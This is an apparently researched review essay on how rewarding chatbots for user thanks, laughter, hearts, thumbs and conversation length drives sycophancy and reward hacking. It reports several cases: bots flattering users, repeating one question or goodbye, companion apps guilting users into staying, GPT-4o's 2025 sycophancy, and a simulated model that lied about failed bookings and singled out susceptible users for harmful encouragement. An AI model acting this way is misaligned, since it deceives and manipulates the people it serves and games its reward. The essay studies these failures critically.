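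| Supportive | "that's a good idea", "you're right", "I'm in the same boat" | "you're right, 18 minus 12 is 5" |
| Cheerful | "excited", "glad", "great", "happy" | "i'm not happy" |
| Complimentary | "i like you", "you are beautiful", "you're a good" | "you're a good distance from home" |

The KL-control bot's first reply to "hey, what's up?" is, by these lists, polite ("have a great day") and cheerful ("great" and "the best"). Its second reply is cheerful ("excited"). Neither contains a compliment or a supportive phrase, so the exchange illustrates pleasantries rather than flattery. The lists also overlap, since "you are the best" is a compliment that contains the cheerful phrase "the best".

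Misfires like those in the table are probably rare and would affect all the bots to some extent. A bigger problem is that Jaques and colleagues wrote the lists after the conversations, as they openly state. Someone who has read cheerful transcripts will tend to list phrases from them, and the trained bots will then score well almost automatically. The counts can still describe how the bots differ, but they are weaker evidence than counts from a list written in advance or from a new set of conversations.

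Some bots were trained on a single reward. The one trained to make users laugh became the most supportive and cheerful, even though its users hardly ever laughed. The one trained to elicit more words from users became very polite. Neither reward measured the bot's own tone, so if these bots really did become friendlier, they learned it from users' reactions in the logged conversations.

There is some reason for caution about the laughter bot. If laughs were also rare in the log, its training depended on a few exchanges, and anything those exchanges happened to share could have strongly affected the bot. The 2020 paper repeats the observation that laughter-trained bots are "extremely supportive and cheerful". By then the group had trained a second laughter bot on a new base model and a larger log, but it isn't clear whether they saw the same behavior again or carried the sentence over from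 the preprint.

### How a compliment earns reward

In 2019 Jaques and colleagues attached a "presumably" to their explanation for the shift in tone. A fuller version of the likely mechanism has four steps:

1. The bot says something nice, and the user thanks it.
2. DeepMoji, the emoji model, gives the thanks a high sentiment score.
3. Training on the log raises the estimated value of saying nice things.
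4. The pretrained model already considers such phrases likely, so the KL penalty for using them more often is small.

Transcripts include examples of the first step, such as one in the preprint where a user thanks Batch Q even for a garbled compliment. The second step is very likely, because DeepMoji was trained on tweets, where thanks tend to come with heart and smiley emojis.

The third step favours stock phrases over good replies. "Have a great day" fits almost any conversation, so it can occur in the log many times, with many users, and provide plenty of evidence about how people respond. "Did your sister get the job?" might be a much better reply, but it makes sense in only one conversation and may occur once or never, so the network has to estimate its value from similar questions elsewhere in the log.

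The low discount factor adds to this by giving little weight to later rewards. The user thanks the bot for a compliment in the next message, but if they get bored after the fifth compliment, that barely lowers the estimated value of the first.

The evidence for the fourth step is how the models talked before any reinforcement learning. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, the baseline without reinforcement learning answers "hey" with "hi. nice to meet you." and soon says it is "really excited". One of the chatbots Ghandeharioun and colleagues built, also without reinforcement learning, responded to "i love you" with "thank you for the kind words". While talking to itself, it said "that's a good idea" and "i am in the same boat", both on the supportive list. People on r/CasualConversation are often nice to each other, and a model trained on their conversations learns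 to talk the same way.

The formula for a single choice shows that a policy can make an already likely reply much more common while diverging little from the prior. Suppose that a compliment has a prior probability of 0.05 and earns 2 units more reward than any other reply. With *c* at 2, the best policy raises its probability to about 0.125, which is a KL divergence of 0.04 nats from the prior. A garbled compliment with the same reward but a prior probability of 0.00001 would only rise to about 0.00003. Using it in one reply out of eight would require a divergence of 1.06 nats, about 25 times as much.

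So the penalty keeps out garbled compliments, but it has no way of telling that a probable reply is empty.

### Do compliments cause the warm replies?

The mechanism works only if people respond more warmly to friendly replies than to others. Polite people may write warm messages whatever the bot says. If they did this equally after every reply, every reply would get the same reward and the bot would learn nothing from it.

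Even if compliments don't cause warm responses, the two could go together in the log because both are more common in conversations with cheerful people. A cheerful user opens with a cheerful message, the bot continues in the same tone, as the pretrained model has learned to do, and the user then writes another cheerful message.

Q-learning partly addresses this, since it estimates the value of a reply given the conversation so far, including how friendly the user has been. The logged bots' replies were also partly random. VHRED models, for instance, draw a random vector before each reply, so two users who sent the same opening message could get different answers, a bit like in a randomized experiment. But conversations almost never stay identical beyond the opening, so the network must compare replies given to different people in different conversations, with only a few messages to estimate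 how friendly each person is.

The live trials are better evidence, because people there talked to bots that had learned different habits. They point in different directions:

- In 2020, the bot trained to sound positive drew the warmest reactions of the eight single-reward bots.
- In 2019, the laughter-trained bot, the most supportive and cheerful of all, had a reaction score of −0.01, the joint lowest of the eight, and the lowest vote score.

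Either result could be due to chance, but the 2019 result suggests that friendliness has too weak an effect to show up reliably in a trial of this size, or that the laughter bot's cheerfulness was so generic that people stopped responding to it.

Friendliness seemed to affect how empathetic the bots appeared. The positive-sounding bot of 2020 scored 3.20 for empathy, slightly above the baseline's 3.08, although it scored lowest of the eight bots for quality, diversity and relatedness. The laughter bot of 2019 came second of eight for empathy and last for relatedness. People apparently found these bots kind but noticed that their replies had little to do with the conversation, as one would expect from bots that rely on stock phrases.

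### The same kinds of reward without any users

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, Jaques and several others from the project worked with Abdelrhman Saleh to train chatbots by self-play instead of on the human logs. Each practice conversation started with a sentence from the Reddit data and stopped at seven utterances, because longer ones tended to degenerate and go off topic.

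There were five rewards, for positive sentiment, questions, low repetition, similarity to the other speaker's message, and low toxicity. Software computed all of them from the generated text, so no person's reaction entered the training. The bot learned by minimizing

L = −(αR ln p(z|s) + βR ln π(a|z, s)),

where *z* is the random vector drawn before a reply, *a* is the reply's words, and *R* is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow. Minimizing this raises the probability of choices that led to high rewards. The weights α and β set how much of the adjustment goes to the vector and how much to the words. A simpler comparison method, REINFORCE, adjusted only the probabilities of the words. Neither objective includes a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model.

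These bots also became ingratiating. The one trained for positive sentiment told a user who liked reading and cycling, "i'm so excited for you!" When the user thanked it, it added, "you're a good person". The bot had learned that positive words score well. No user had ever rewarded it for anything, though the transcript reads as if it had learned to please people.

That complicates the evidence from 2020, because by then the reward mixture gave the bot's own sentiment the same weight as the user's. The KL-control bot that was "so excited to meet new people" could have learned its enthusiasm from either reward. The 2019 mixture didn't reward the bot's own tone, so the friendlier language in the preprint is better evidence that the bots learned it from users' reactions. The laughter and words-elicited bots provide even better evidence, since each had only one reward, which came from the user.

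The low-toxicity bot also turned to flattery, but for a different reason. Its training penalized replies that a classifier considered likely to be toxic. The classifier had learned from 160,000 comments labelled for insults, threats, obscenity and similar problems. In a test with 10,000 messages, the training cut the share of replies with a swear word from 1.5% to less than a third of that. When a user told the bot "you're so stupid", it replied "you're cute". In another chat, it replied to "that's just stupid" with "i'm sorry you had to go through that." The training didn't directly reward compliments or sympathy, but they are very safe replies for a bot trained to avoid offending people.

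The cheerful bots didn't have longer conversations, either. Average chats with the ten single-reward bots in that study lasted between 10.7 and 13.0 turns, and the two bots trained for sentiment were near the bottom, at 11.0 and 11.1.

### Two routes to questions

A chatbot can learn to ask more questions through a bot reward or a user reward. The question reward, which is a bot reward, encourages them directly. User rewards for longer conversations or more words from the user may also encourage them, even without a question reward, because questions invite answers.

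Removing the question reward would stop the direct route but not the indirect one. The 2020 mixture had no reward for length or for words elicited, so its bots most likely asked questions because of the direct reward. The 2019 mixture rewarded questions, length and words elicited, so its bots' questions could have come from either route.

Only results from the bots trained on conversation length alone or on words elicited alone can distinguish the two routes. That evidence is thin, since Jaques and colleagues mainly noted that the words-elicited bot was polite. Perhaps polite replies also encourage people to write more. A simple test of the indirect route would be to count how often these two bots asked questions, compared with the baseline.

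The KL penalty does little to stop the drift toward questions, whichever route causes it, because the pretrained model asks questions too. The baseline without RL training asked one user, out of nowhere, "what is the most dangerous thing you've ever done?" The user told it about riding a bike without a helmet, so a question that ignores the conversation can still get a decent answer.

In the self-play study, the same question reward led to very different bots. A reply earned the reward only if it contained both a question word and a question mark, a slightly stricter rule than the one Jaques and colleagues used. The bot trained with REINFORCE asked one question over and over. It earned more question reward than the bot whose training also adjusted the vector behind each reply, but people gave it the lowest total rating of the ten single-reward bots, 9.80, and gave the other bot the highest,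 14.14.

Even the better bot did not respond well to what users said. In a sample chat, it asks "what do you do for fun?", hears that the user likes reading, then asks "what do you like to do in your life?" When the user mentions friends and fun classes, it says "i'm in the same boat." This is ingratiating drift by the definition above, but it may also have been an improvement. People rated the bot's quality at 3.27, compared with 2.84 for the baseline, although the two ratings come from separate studies. A question gives the user something to talk about, unlike a string of good wishes.

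### Is politeness a fair thing to aim for?

Jaques and colleagues offer the defence that a developer may want a polite bot even if politeness lowers its ratings somewhat. This is reasonable for some applications. The self-play study gives the example of making a technical-support system more polite, and people who contact technical support don't need it to be especially good at conversation.

More recent research on sycophancy offers some support for this view. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) notes that politeness and cooperative dialogue can look like sycophancy but still be beneficial in many settings. Developers who treat all such behavior as a single fault risk training away what helps users.

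The objection is that a reward based on messages like "Thank you, that's very sweet" measures the user's courtesy but treats it as a sign of a good reply. A well-mannered person writes this after a kind remark, whether or not the remark was useful. The KL-control bot had just failed to answer a simple question, yet it would have been rewarded if the exchange had been in its training log.

*Position* (2026), which advocates optimizing language models for people's well-being, describes a more serious version of this problem. It argues that when training rewards affirmation, models learn to confuse emotional support with endorsement of what the user believes or plans to do. The chatbots of 2019 had picked up the phrase "that's a good idea" from Reddit, but they could hardly endorse anything because they barely followed the conversation. A model that can follow the conversation can use the same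 phrase to endorse a user's plan to quit a medication.

In his bachelor's thesis, *Towards Social and Interpretable Neural Dialog Systems*, which includes the self-play study, Saleh (2020) wrote that a system trained to influence people's emotions must be "skillful and prudent" in using that ability. He was thinking of uses such as therapy, and argued that developers should be able to inspect what a model has learned before they deploy it there.

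The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of reward. If a company wants a polite bot, it can reward politeness in the bot's own text, decide how much is enough and check whether the answers are still useful. The bot can easily exploit such a reward, as the repeated question shows, but the exploitation is also easy to see. A reward for users' warmth has no natural limit, because more thanks always earn more reward, and the bot can get thanks without being helpful. The defence by Jaques and colleagues works well for rewarding the bot's politeness, but less well for rewarding users' warmth.

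## Conversation length as a reward in larger deployments

Like users' thanks, conversation length has no natural limit as a reward. The 2019 project could hardly test the effects of this, because its chats were short and its users were paid workers. In 2023, two groups published experiments with millions of messages from people who could leave at any time.

### Chai Research: engagement as the goal

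Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with characters designed as friends, mentors or fictional figures. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) call engagement and entertainment "the critical property to optimise" in a social chatbot. Like Jaques and colleagues, they assume that people keep talking when they enjoy a conversation. But they also judged success by how much people used the app, so their tests could not have shown whether a chatbot held people's attention without pleasing them.

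They labelled a reply as engaging if the user sent at least *K* more messages after it. If *K* is 2 and a user leaves after the chatbot's sixth reply, the first four replies count as engaging and the last two don't. This almost reverses the 2019 length formula, which gave most of its reward to the replies just before the end and showed little connection with users' votes. The new labels make more sense if people leave because of what they have just read, but they also mark the last replies as unengaging when a user leaves for an unrelated reason, such as dinner.

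A small language model, GPT-2, learned to predict the label from the recent conversation and a proposed reply. The chatbot was GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that the company had fine-tuned on novels after finding that ordinary dialogue data made it bland. For each turn, the chatbot wrote *N* candidate replies, usually four, and the app sent the one with the highest predicted engagement. This method, called best-of-N sampling, doesn't change the chatbot's weights and can only pick replies the chatbot might have written anyway, which limits drift in roughly the way a KL penalty does.

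The company then ran live A/B tests, in which randomly chosen groups of users got the chatbot with or without the reward model. Irvine and colleagues report that average conversation length rose by up to 70% and that retention, the share of users who come back, rose by more than 30%. The retention figure is relative, so if 10% of users would otherwise return on day 30, a 30% rise would bring that to 13%.

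Each tenfold increase in training examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, compared with 5 for a tenfold larger reward model. Choosing from 16 candidate replies instead of four made conversations about 14% longer, but it required more computing and risked slowing the chatbot down. Conversation length evidently depends on reply speed as well as the quality of the conversation. When the company deliberately delayed replies by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter.

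### Longer chats or returning users

The one experiment that measured both conversation length and retention is evidence against the abstract's claim that the longer conversations "translate" into higher retention. For thirty days, separate groups of new users talked to chatbots whose reward models were trained to predict different labels. One label was whether the user kept writing, and another was whether the user did not press a button to get a different reply (a retry).

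| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retries | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Retention improved least with the chatbot that lengthened conversations most. The chatbot trained to avoid retries barely lengthened them, but improved retention twice as much. The difference in retention was 12.6 points, with a combined margin of error of about 6. Longer conversations therefore don't necessarily make users more likely to return.

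Reward models that predicted users' star ratings did worse on the company's measure, lengthening conversations by 1% to 10%. About 84% of ratings were the maximum four stars, which left little to learn from. But measuring conversation length favored the models trained on it, and the ratings-based models had no retention test. The paper is a rough draft in places, with an "X" where some results should be, so the smaller comparisons deserve some caution.

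### What different signals did to BlenderBot

The Chai tests recorded what users did but not what the selected replies were like. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, using 3.1 million messages that Meta's chatbot BlenderBot sent to the public between August 2022 and January 2023. For each signal, such as a long or joyful answer from the user, they trained a classifier to predict whether a reply would get it. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate replies, and the classifier picked the one it scored highest.

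Crowdworkers compared each chosen reply with the ordinary chatbot's reply to the same conversation, with five votes per pair. GPT-3.5 checked 200 replies per signal for unwanted behavior. The lead in the table is the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost.

| Signal | Lead | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeks information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary chatbot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
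| None, but most probable candidate chosen | +3.0 | 16.0% | 7.0% | 43.0% |
| Any answer | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| Answer of 5+ words | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% | 56.0% |
| Answer of 20+ words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| Positive or neutral answer, 5+ words | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% | 60.0% |
| Positive answer, 5+ words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 41.0% |
| Joyful answer, 5+ words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

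Rewarding a chatbot whenever the user answered produced the most controversial version, and people liked it no better than the original. Pang and colleagues suggest that it may have been provoking users into answering one more time. The joy signal halved the number of controversial replies.

With 200 replies per row, the increase from 34 controversial replies to 49 could just about be due to chance, and the increase in unfriendly ones easily could be. The difference between 49 when any answer was rewarded and 17 when a joyful answer was rewarded is far too large to be chance. A company could count any of these signals as "engagement", yet rewarding them pushed the same chatbot in opposite directions, so a developer who rewards engagement still has to decide whether an angry answer counts.

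The joy signal has its own drawback. Pang and colleagues point out that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects, such as social injustice or someone's bad day. Their crowdworkers were unlikely to penalize this, because the instructions defined a good reply as sensible, engaging and friendly. The workers also read other people's conversations rather than having their own, and no live users talked to the reranked chatbots. So the study shows how the signals changed BlenderBot's replies, but not whether those replies had the intended effect on people.

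The last column shows that information-seeking rose under every signal, to as much as 60%, although none of them scored the chatbot's own questions. Part of the rise came from the selection procedure, since picking the most probable candidate without any feedback raised it to 43%. Two signals raised it clearly above that level: any answer of at least five words, and a positive or neutral answer of the same length. Their results are better evidence than the 2019 trials offered that a user reward can teach a chatbot to ask questions. Under the same two signals, off-topic questions rose from 3% to 8% of replies.

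### When length does reflect enjoyment

There is a reasonable case for rewarding conversation length. For companionship and entertainment chatbots, the conversation is the product, so it matters whether people want more of it. For a technical-support bot, though, a long conversation usually means that the problem remains unsolved. Leaving is also a more reliable signal than a rating, because it takes no effort and requires no opinion about chatbots.

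The Chai data give this argument some support. The reward model trained only to keep people writing reduced retries by 8.7%, slightly more than the model trained to avoid them. It also brought more people back. If its longer conversations had come purely from pestering users, retries should have risen and fewer people should have come back.

BlenderBot's results help show which kind of length is informative. Predicting an answer of 20 words or more gave the largest lead with the crowdworkers, 12 points, while predicting any answer gave none. People seldom bother to type 20 words to a chatbot that bores them, but they may do so to one that insults them, which would explain the unfriendly replies. When the researchers removed off-topic, controversial, insincere and unfriendly replies from the comparison, the lead for long answers grew to about 16 points. The signal seems useful as long as something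 else screens out bad replies that also draw long answers.

The length of a whole conversation was much harder to use. Pang and colleagues also tried to predict how many more turns a user would take, but their classifiers were right at most 59% of the time on a test where guessing would score 50%, so they dropped the signal. A single reply apparently has much less influence on how long a conversation lasts than the user's mood, free time and reasons for being there.

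### Keeping people from saying goodbye

The difference between enjoyment and conversation length is clearest when a user is trying to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how six companion apps respond to a goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a character and then said it was leaving. They repeated this 200 times per app and classified the replies by hand.

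Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, gave no manipulative replies. In the other five apps, 37% of the replies were manipulative, and PolyBuzz had the highest rate, at 59%. For example, the character would complain that the user was leaving too soon, imply that it would suffer, or describe physically holding the user back.

Chai had the lowest rate of the five, 13.5%, although it is the company that had published its method for training on conversation length. Clingy goodbyes therefore may not come from a length reward. The audit doesn't show how any of the companies trained their models, and a character might beg the user to stay because a writer made it possessive or because the underlying model was trained on a lot of romantic fiction.

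The researchers then tested whether such replies work. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults talked for 15 minutes to a companion built on GPT-4 and sent it a farewell. The companion gave one of six replies, after which people could leave or continue:

- After a polite goodbye, people sent 0.23 more messages on average and stayed for 16 seconds.
- After "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!", they sent 0.93 messages and stayed for 42 seconds.
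- After "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing.", they sent 3.60 messages and stayed for 98 seconds.

The paper's headline figure of "up to 14×" more engagement must refer to the number of messages, since time increased only about sixfold. The most effective line kept people for less than an extra minute and a half. These were paid participants finishing a task, and someone attached to a companion chatbot might respond quite differently.

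In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the promise of "one more thing" raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale but left enjoyment at about 57, so people did not stay because they were having fun. The promise worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15. The researchers also read 250 of the continued conversations from the first experiment. In about three-quarters of them, the person said again that they wanted to leave, and many people were just being polite to the chatbot.

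A length reward would count nearly all of this as success. Under the simplest Chai label, with *K* at 1, even a user's reply of "I really have to go" labels the chatbot's previous message as engaging. If candidate replies sometimes include a line like "before you go", a reward model trained on this label is likely to score them above the others.

Rewarding retention would probably penalize the crudest tactics, since people who feel manipulated are likely to quit the app, but it would miss the most effective one. De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people a short exchange and asked how likely they would be to quit. The average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral goodbye, 70 after the needy reply, 74 after a reply that described grabbing the user's arm, and 43 after "one more thing". These are stated intentions, and people might behave differently in practice.

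### Current assistants, and what companies say they optimize

People can also have very long conversations with general-purpose assistants. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Most of the conversations were with OpenAI's GPT-4o. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations went on for more than twice as long as after other messages. They also tended to go on longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient.

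These are correlations in a small group of people chosen because their experiences had gone badly. A declaration of love may prolong a conversation, or people who are already deeply involved may be more likely to declare love. Moore and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and note that chatbot providers often say they don't optimize for time spent.

Even if that statement is true, a model could still learn to keep a distressed person talking without anyone having rewarded length. As *Position* argues, training on people's choices between two single replies already favours whatever feels supportive at that moment, and product incentives add to the pressure.

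Differences between companies suggest that these habits depend on training choices. *CoMPASS* (2026) tested how eight models from four providers responded to users who were forming a parasocial attachment, a one-sided bond like a fan's to a celebrity. Every model encouraged it in at least one scenario. Average scores ranged from 0.14 for a small Claude model to 0.99, and models from the same provider were more alike than models of similar size. The results don't show which part of training was responsible.

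Learning to engage people can also be harmless. *New AI-Driven Tools for Enhancing Campus Well-being* (2026) describes an interview chatbot that used reinforcement learning to choose what kind of question to ask next. It learned that validating people's answers kept them engaged, and its use of minimal follow-up prompts rose from 0.4% of its moves to between 6% and 10%. Good human interviewers do much the same, and an interview, unlike open-ended chat, has a purpose and an end.

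### Laws on engagement-seeking chatbots

Legislators began to address this directly in 2026. California's first companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect that January. According to *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026), the laws that Washington and Oregon enacted in March went further by covering engagement and design.

Oregon Legislature's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop companions from giving minors rewards or affirmations meant to maximize the time they spend. Operators have the same duty to prevent replies that induce guilt when a user wants to leave. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. The law defines companions partly by their asking unprompted questions about emotional topics. Rewarding a chatbot for users' answers may well encourage such questions.

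The Washington Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also protects minors. Its list of "manipulative engagement techniques" includes excessive praise designed to prolong use, simulated distress when a user says goodbye, and statements designed to discourage breaks.

Both laws cover appeals to guilt and loneliness more clearly than appeals to curiosity. "I want to say one more thing" expresses no distress and asks for no sympathy, so it seems to fall outside Oregon's rule on goodbyes, though Washington's ban on discouraging breaks might cover it. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that California's September 2026 child-protection bills include limits on chatbot sessions. A time limit works regardless of which tactic the chatbot has learned.

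China's rules protect adults too. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarizes measures in force since July 15. When a user asks to exit, the provider must stop promptly and may not obstruct the exit by continuing to interact, which would seem to rule out replies such as "one more thing". Providers also may not cater excessively to users or induce emotional dependence. After every two hours of continuous use, they must remind users who show signs of dependence how long they have been talking. The fines are small, at most about $30,000 even when a violation harms someone's life or health.

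None of these rules bans conversation length as a training signal. China's rules come closest to regulating the training itself, because they require providers to get separate consent before training on sensitive personal information from users' chats. Conversations with a companion chatbot are likely to contain a lot of it.

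## Users' warm reactions as a reward in larger deployments

Companies have also trained chatbots on signs that users liked a reply. These signs are closer to the sentiment and laughter rewards of 2019 than conversation length is. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained versions of its assistant, Meta AI, to earn more heart reactions, which users give by pressing and holding a message and choosing the heart emoji.

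Hearts are explicit feedback, like the votes on neural.chat, because people press them on purpose. Han and colleagues nevertheless call them implicit. Unlike a vote, a heart expresses affection more than a judgment of quality.

They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of replies with a heart went with 8% higher odds of returning that week, compared with 5% for thumbs up. This is only a correlation, and people who already like an assistant probably both give hearts and come back. Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart, so a rise of 10 percentage points would be very large.

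### Training an assistant to earn hearts

Han and colleagues collected a million examples from the assistant's logs, oversampling those with hearts to make up 10% of the set. They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 to predict from the conversation and the reply whether the user had given a heart. The model scored a reply that had received a heart above one that hadn't about 85% of the time.

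The classifier also predicted how users would react to whole models. Han and colleagues used it to score ten earlier versions of the assistant on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, and the average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts measured in live tests. However, the classifier was poor at telling factual replies from false ones. It also gave low scores to justified refusals, because users seldom give hearts to refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the group relied on a separate safety reward to counteract this.

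They then trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 with three reward models, for helpfulness, safety and hearts. The first two had learned from expert annotators' comparisons. In each round the model wrote four replies to a prompt and learned from the one with the highest score, while a KL penalty limited its drift from the original model. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, and the weight for hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They randomly assigned users to the three resulting versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

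| Measure | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is about 280 extra hearts per million prompts, on top of roughly 1,000. Its 95% confidence interval is 19% to 37%, and the interval for the smaller increase is 0.7% to 19%. Both intervals treat every prompt as independent, but one user can give many hearts, so the real uncertainty is larger and the smaller increase might be due to chance.

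Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentages mean little for a score with no natural zero. The helpfulness model learned from pairs of answers, so a lead of *d* points means annotators would prefer the higher-scoring answer with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)). If the reported scores are on that scale, the drop of 0.25 is a real but modest loss, with annotators choosing the baseline's answer over that of the version trained most heavily for hearts about 56% of the time.

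### Why the assistant kept saying goodbye

The versions trained on hearts were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, though their replies were about as long as before. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

The chatbots of 2019 and BlenderBot had come to ask more questions. Both heart-trained versions of Meta's assistant instead ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline. The difference arises because a laugh or a long answer requires another message from the user, which a question encourages, while people can give a heart without replying and often do so as they leave. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart.

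In one sample, a user greeted Meta's assistant partway through a conversation, and it answered, "Hello! It was nice chatting with you", then said goodbye. This closely resembles the 2019 chatbot's reply to "hey, what's up?", which wished the user a great day. The assistant's reply came from the version with a heart weight of 0.1, which Han and colleagues otherwise describe as free of visible reward hacking (raising the reward in ways its designers didn't want). With the higher weight, the assistant could say goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish.

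When another user said they were having a bad day, the baseline ended its reply by asking, "What's on your mind?" The heart-trained version said that tough times are temporary and offered a list of resources. Training on hearts had removed the habit of asking users questions, which Jaques and colleagues had deliberately encouraged.

The goodbyes explain little of the increase in hearts. Even if adding "bye" doubled a reply's chance of a heart, doing so in another 2.1% of replies would raise the total by only about 2%. The warmer tone probably accounts for more. Shorter conversations could also have contributed, because the test measured hearts per prompt. If people mostly give hearts as they leave, cutting the average conversation from ten prompts to eight would raise the rate by 25% even if users were no happier.

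Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, instead of adding the two scores. That should allow a goodbye when the user is leaving and discourage one after a greeting. They hadn't yet tested this approach. Their published results also don't show whether users of the heart-trained versions came back more often, which was a main reason for choosing hearts.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

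OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025, when 500 million people were using the service each week. By Sunday the company had decided that it was behaving badly and changed the model's instructions. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's "overly supportive but disingenuous" responses to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the update included a new reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, along with changes to memory and fresher training data. OpenAI believed that, together, these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

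The problem went beyond ingratiating drift. OpenAI wrote that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The two accounts leave the role of the thumbs data uncertain. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says only that each change "may have played a part". It doesn't identify the main reward signal, give any weights or report results for a model trained without the thumbs data. The first account also says OpenAI already used thumbs to shape its models, so it's unclear how much difference the additional reward made. Meta's experiment is better evidence about the effect of user feedback, because only the weight on hearts differed between its versions.

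According to OpenAI, the update did well in automatic evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive signals from users. Those signals included thumbs up and thumbs down, which were also part of the training reward. A model trained to get more thumbs up should do well on a test that counts them, so OpenAI could not tell from the result whether the reward was a good one. Its release process had no test for sycophancy at the time. The company promised to add one, and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when the user numbers look good.

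*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a general condition for this kind of failure. Training increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the high-reward replies the original model would write. Evidence from another assistant, Claude, suggests that thumbs up can meet this condition. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Such exchanges received thumbs up at an above-average rate. Claude most often distorted beliefs by sycophantically agreeing with the user. Severe potential to distort beliefs was rare, at about one conversation in 1,300.

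### Models that target susceptible users

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had simulated what might happen if developers trained directly on users' ratings. They used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and other language models played the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model toward replies with good ratings and away from replies with bad ones. There were four settings:

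- Users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave good ratings for encouragement.
- Users asked for a booking that always failed. They couldn't see the failure and gave poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned it.
- Users asked whether to try something risky, such as smoking. If they tried it, they enjoyed it and rated the chatbot higher.
- Users asked political questions that revealed their opinions, and they liked agreement.

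Within a few rounds, the model encouraged drug use, falsely claimed that bookings had succeeded, left out the drawbacks of risky choices and agreed with extreme political views. Because Williams and colleagues had designed these users to reward bad behavior, the result mainly shows that the model's earlier safety training did not prevent such behavior.

In a second, more troubling experiment, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible and had the rest give sensible ratings. The trained model encouraged harmful behavior in the 2% and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It could distinguish the two groups using background descriptions, which presented some users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and others as independent. The effect persisted when no user was described as gullible.

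Averages would hardly reveal this, because a model that harmed every susceptible user and nobody else would have an overall harm rate of only 2%. The targeted model also scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

The remedies worked only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety data, even up to 75% of the training set, did little to fix the therapy chatbot, though it improved scores on safety tests. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training worked better. This stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking at all, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

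The simulation involved no real users, and real feedback might make targeting harder. If susceptible people are 2% of an assistant's users and give hearts at Meta's rate of one message in a thousand, a million messages will contain about 20 hearts from them. But large services collect far more data than that, and their memory features may reveal more about each user than the simulation's short descriptions did.

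### Learning from corrections instead of praise

A heart shows that a user liked a reply but not why, whereas users who respond in writing often explain what was wrong. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) classified users' messages in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. In about 26.5% of the messages, the user tried a request again and included some feedback, while only 1.25% were praise.

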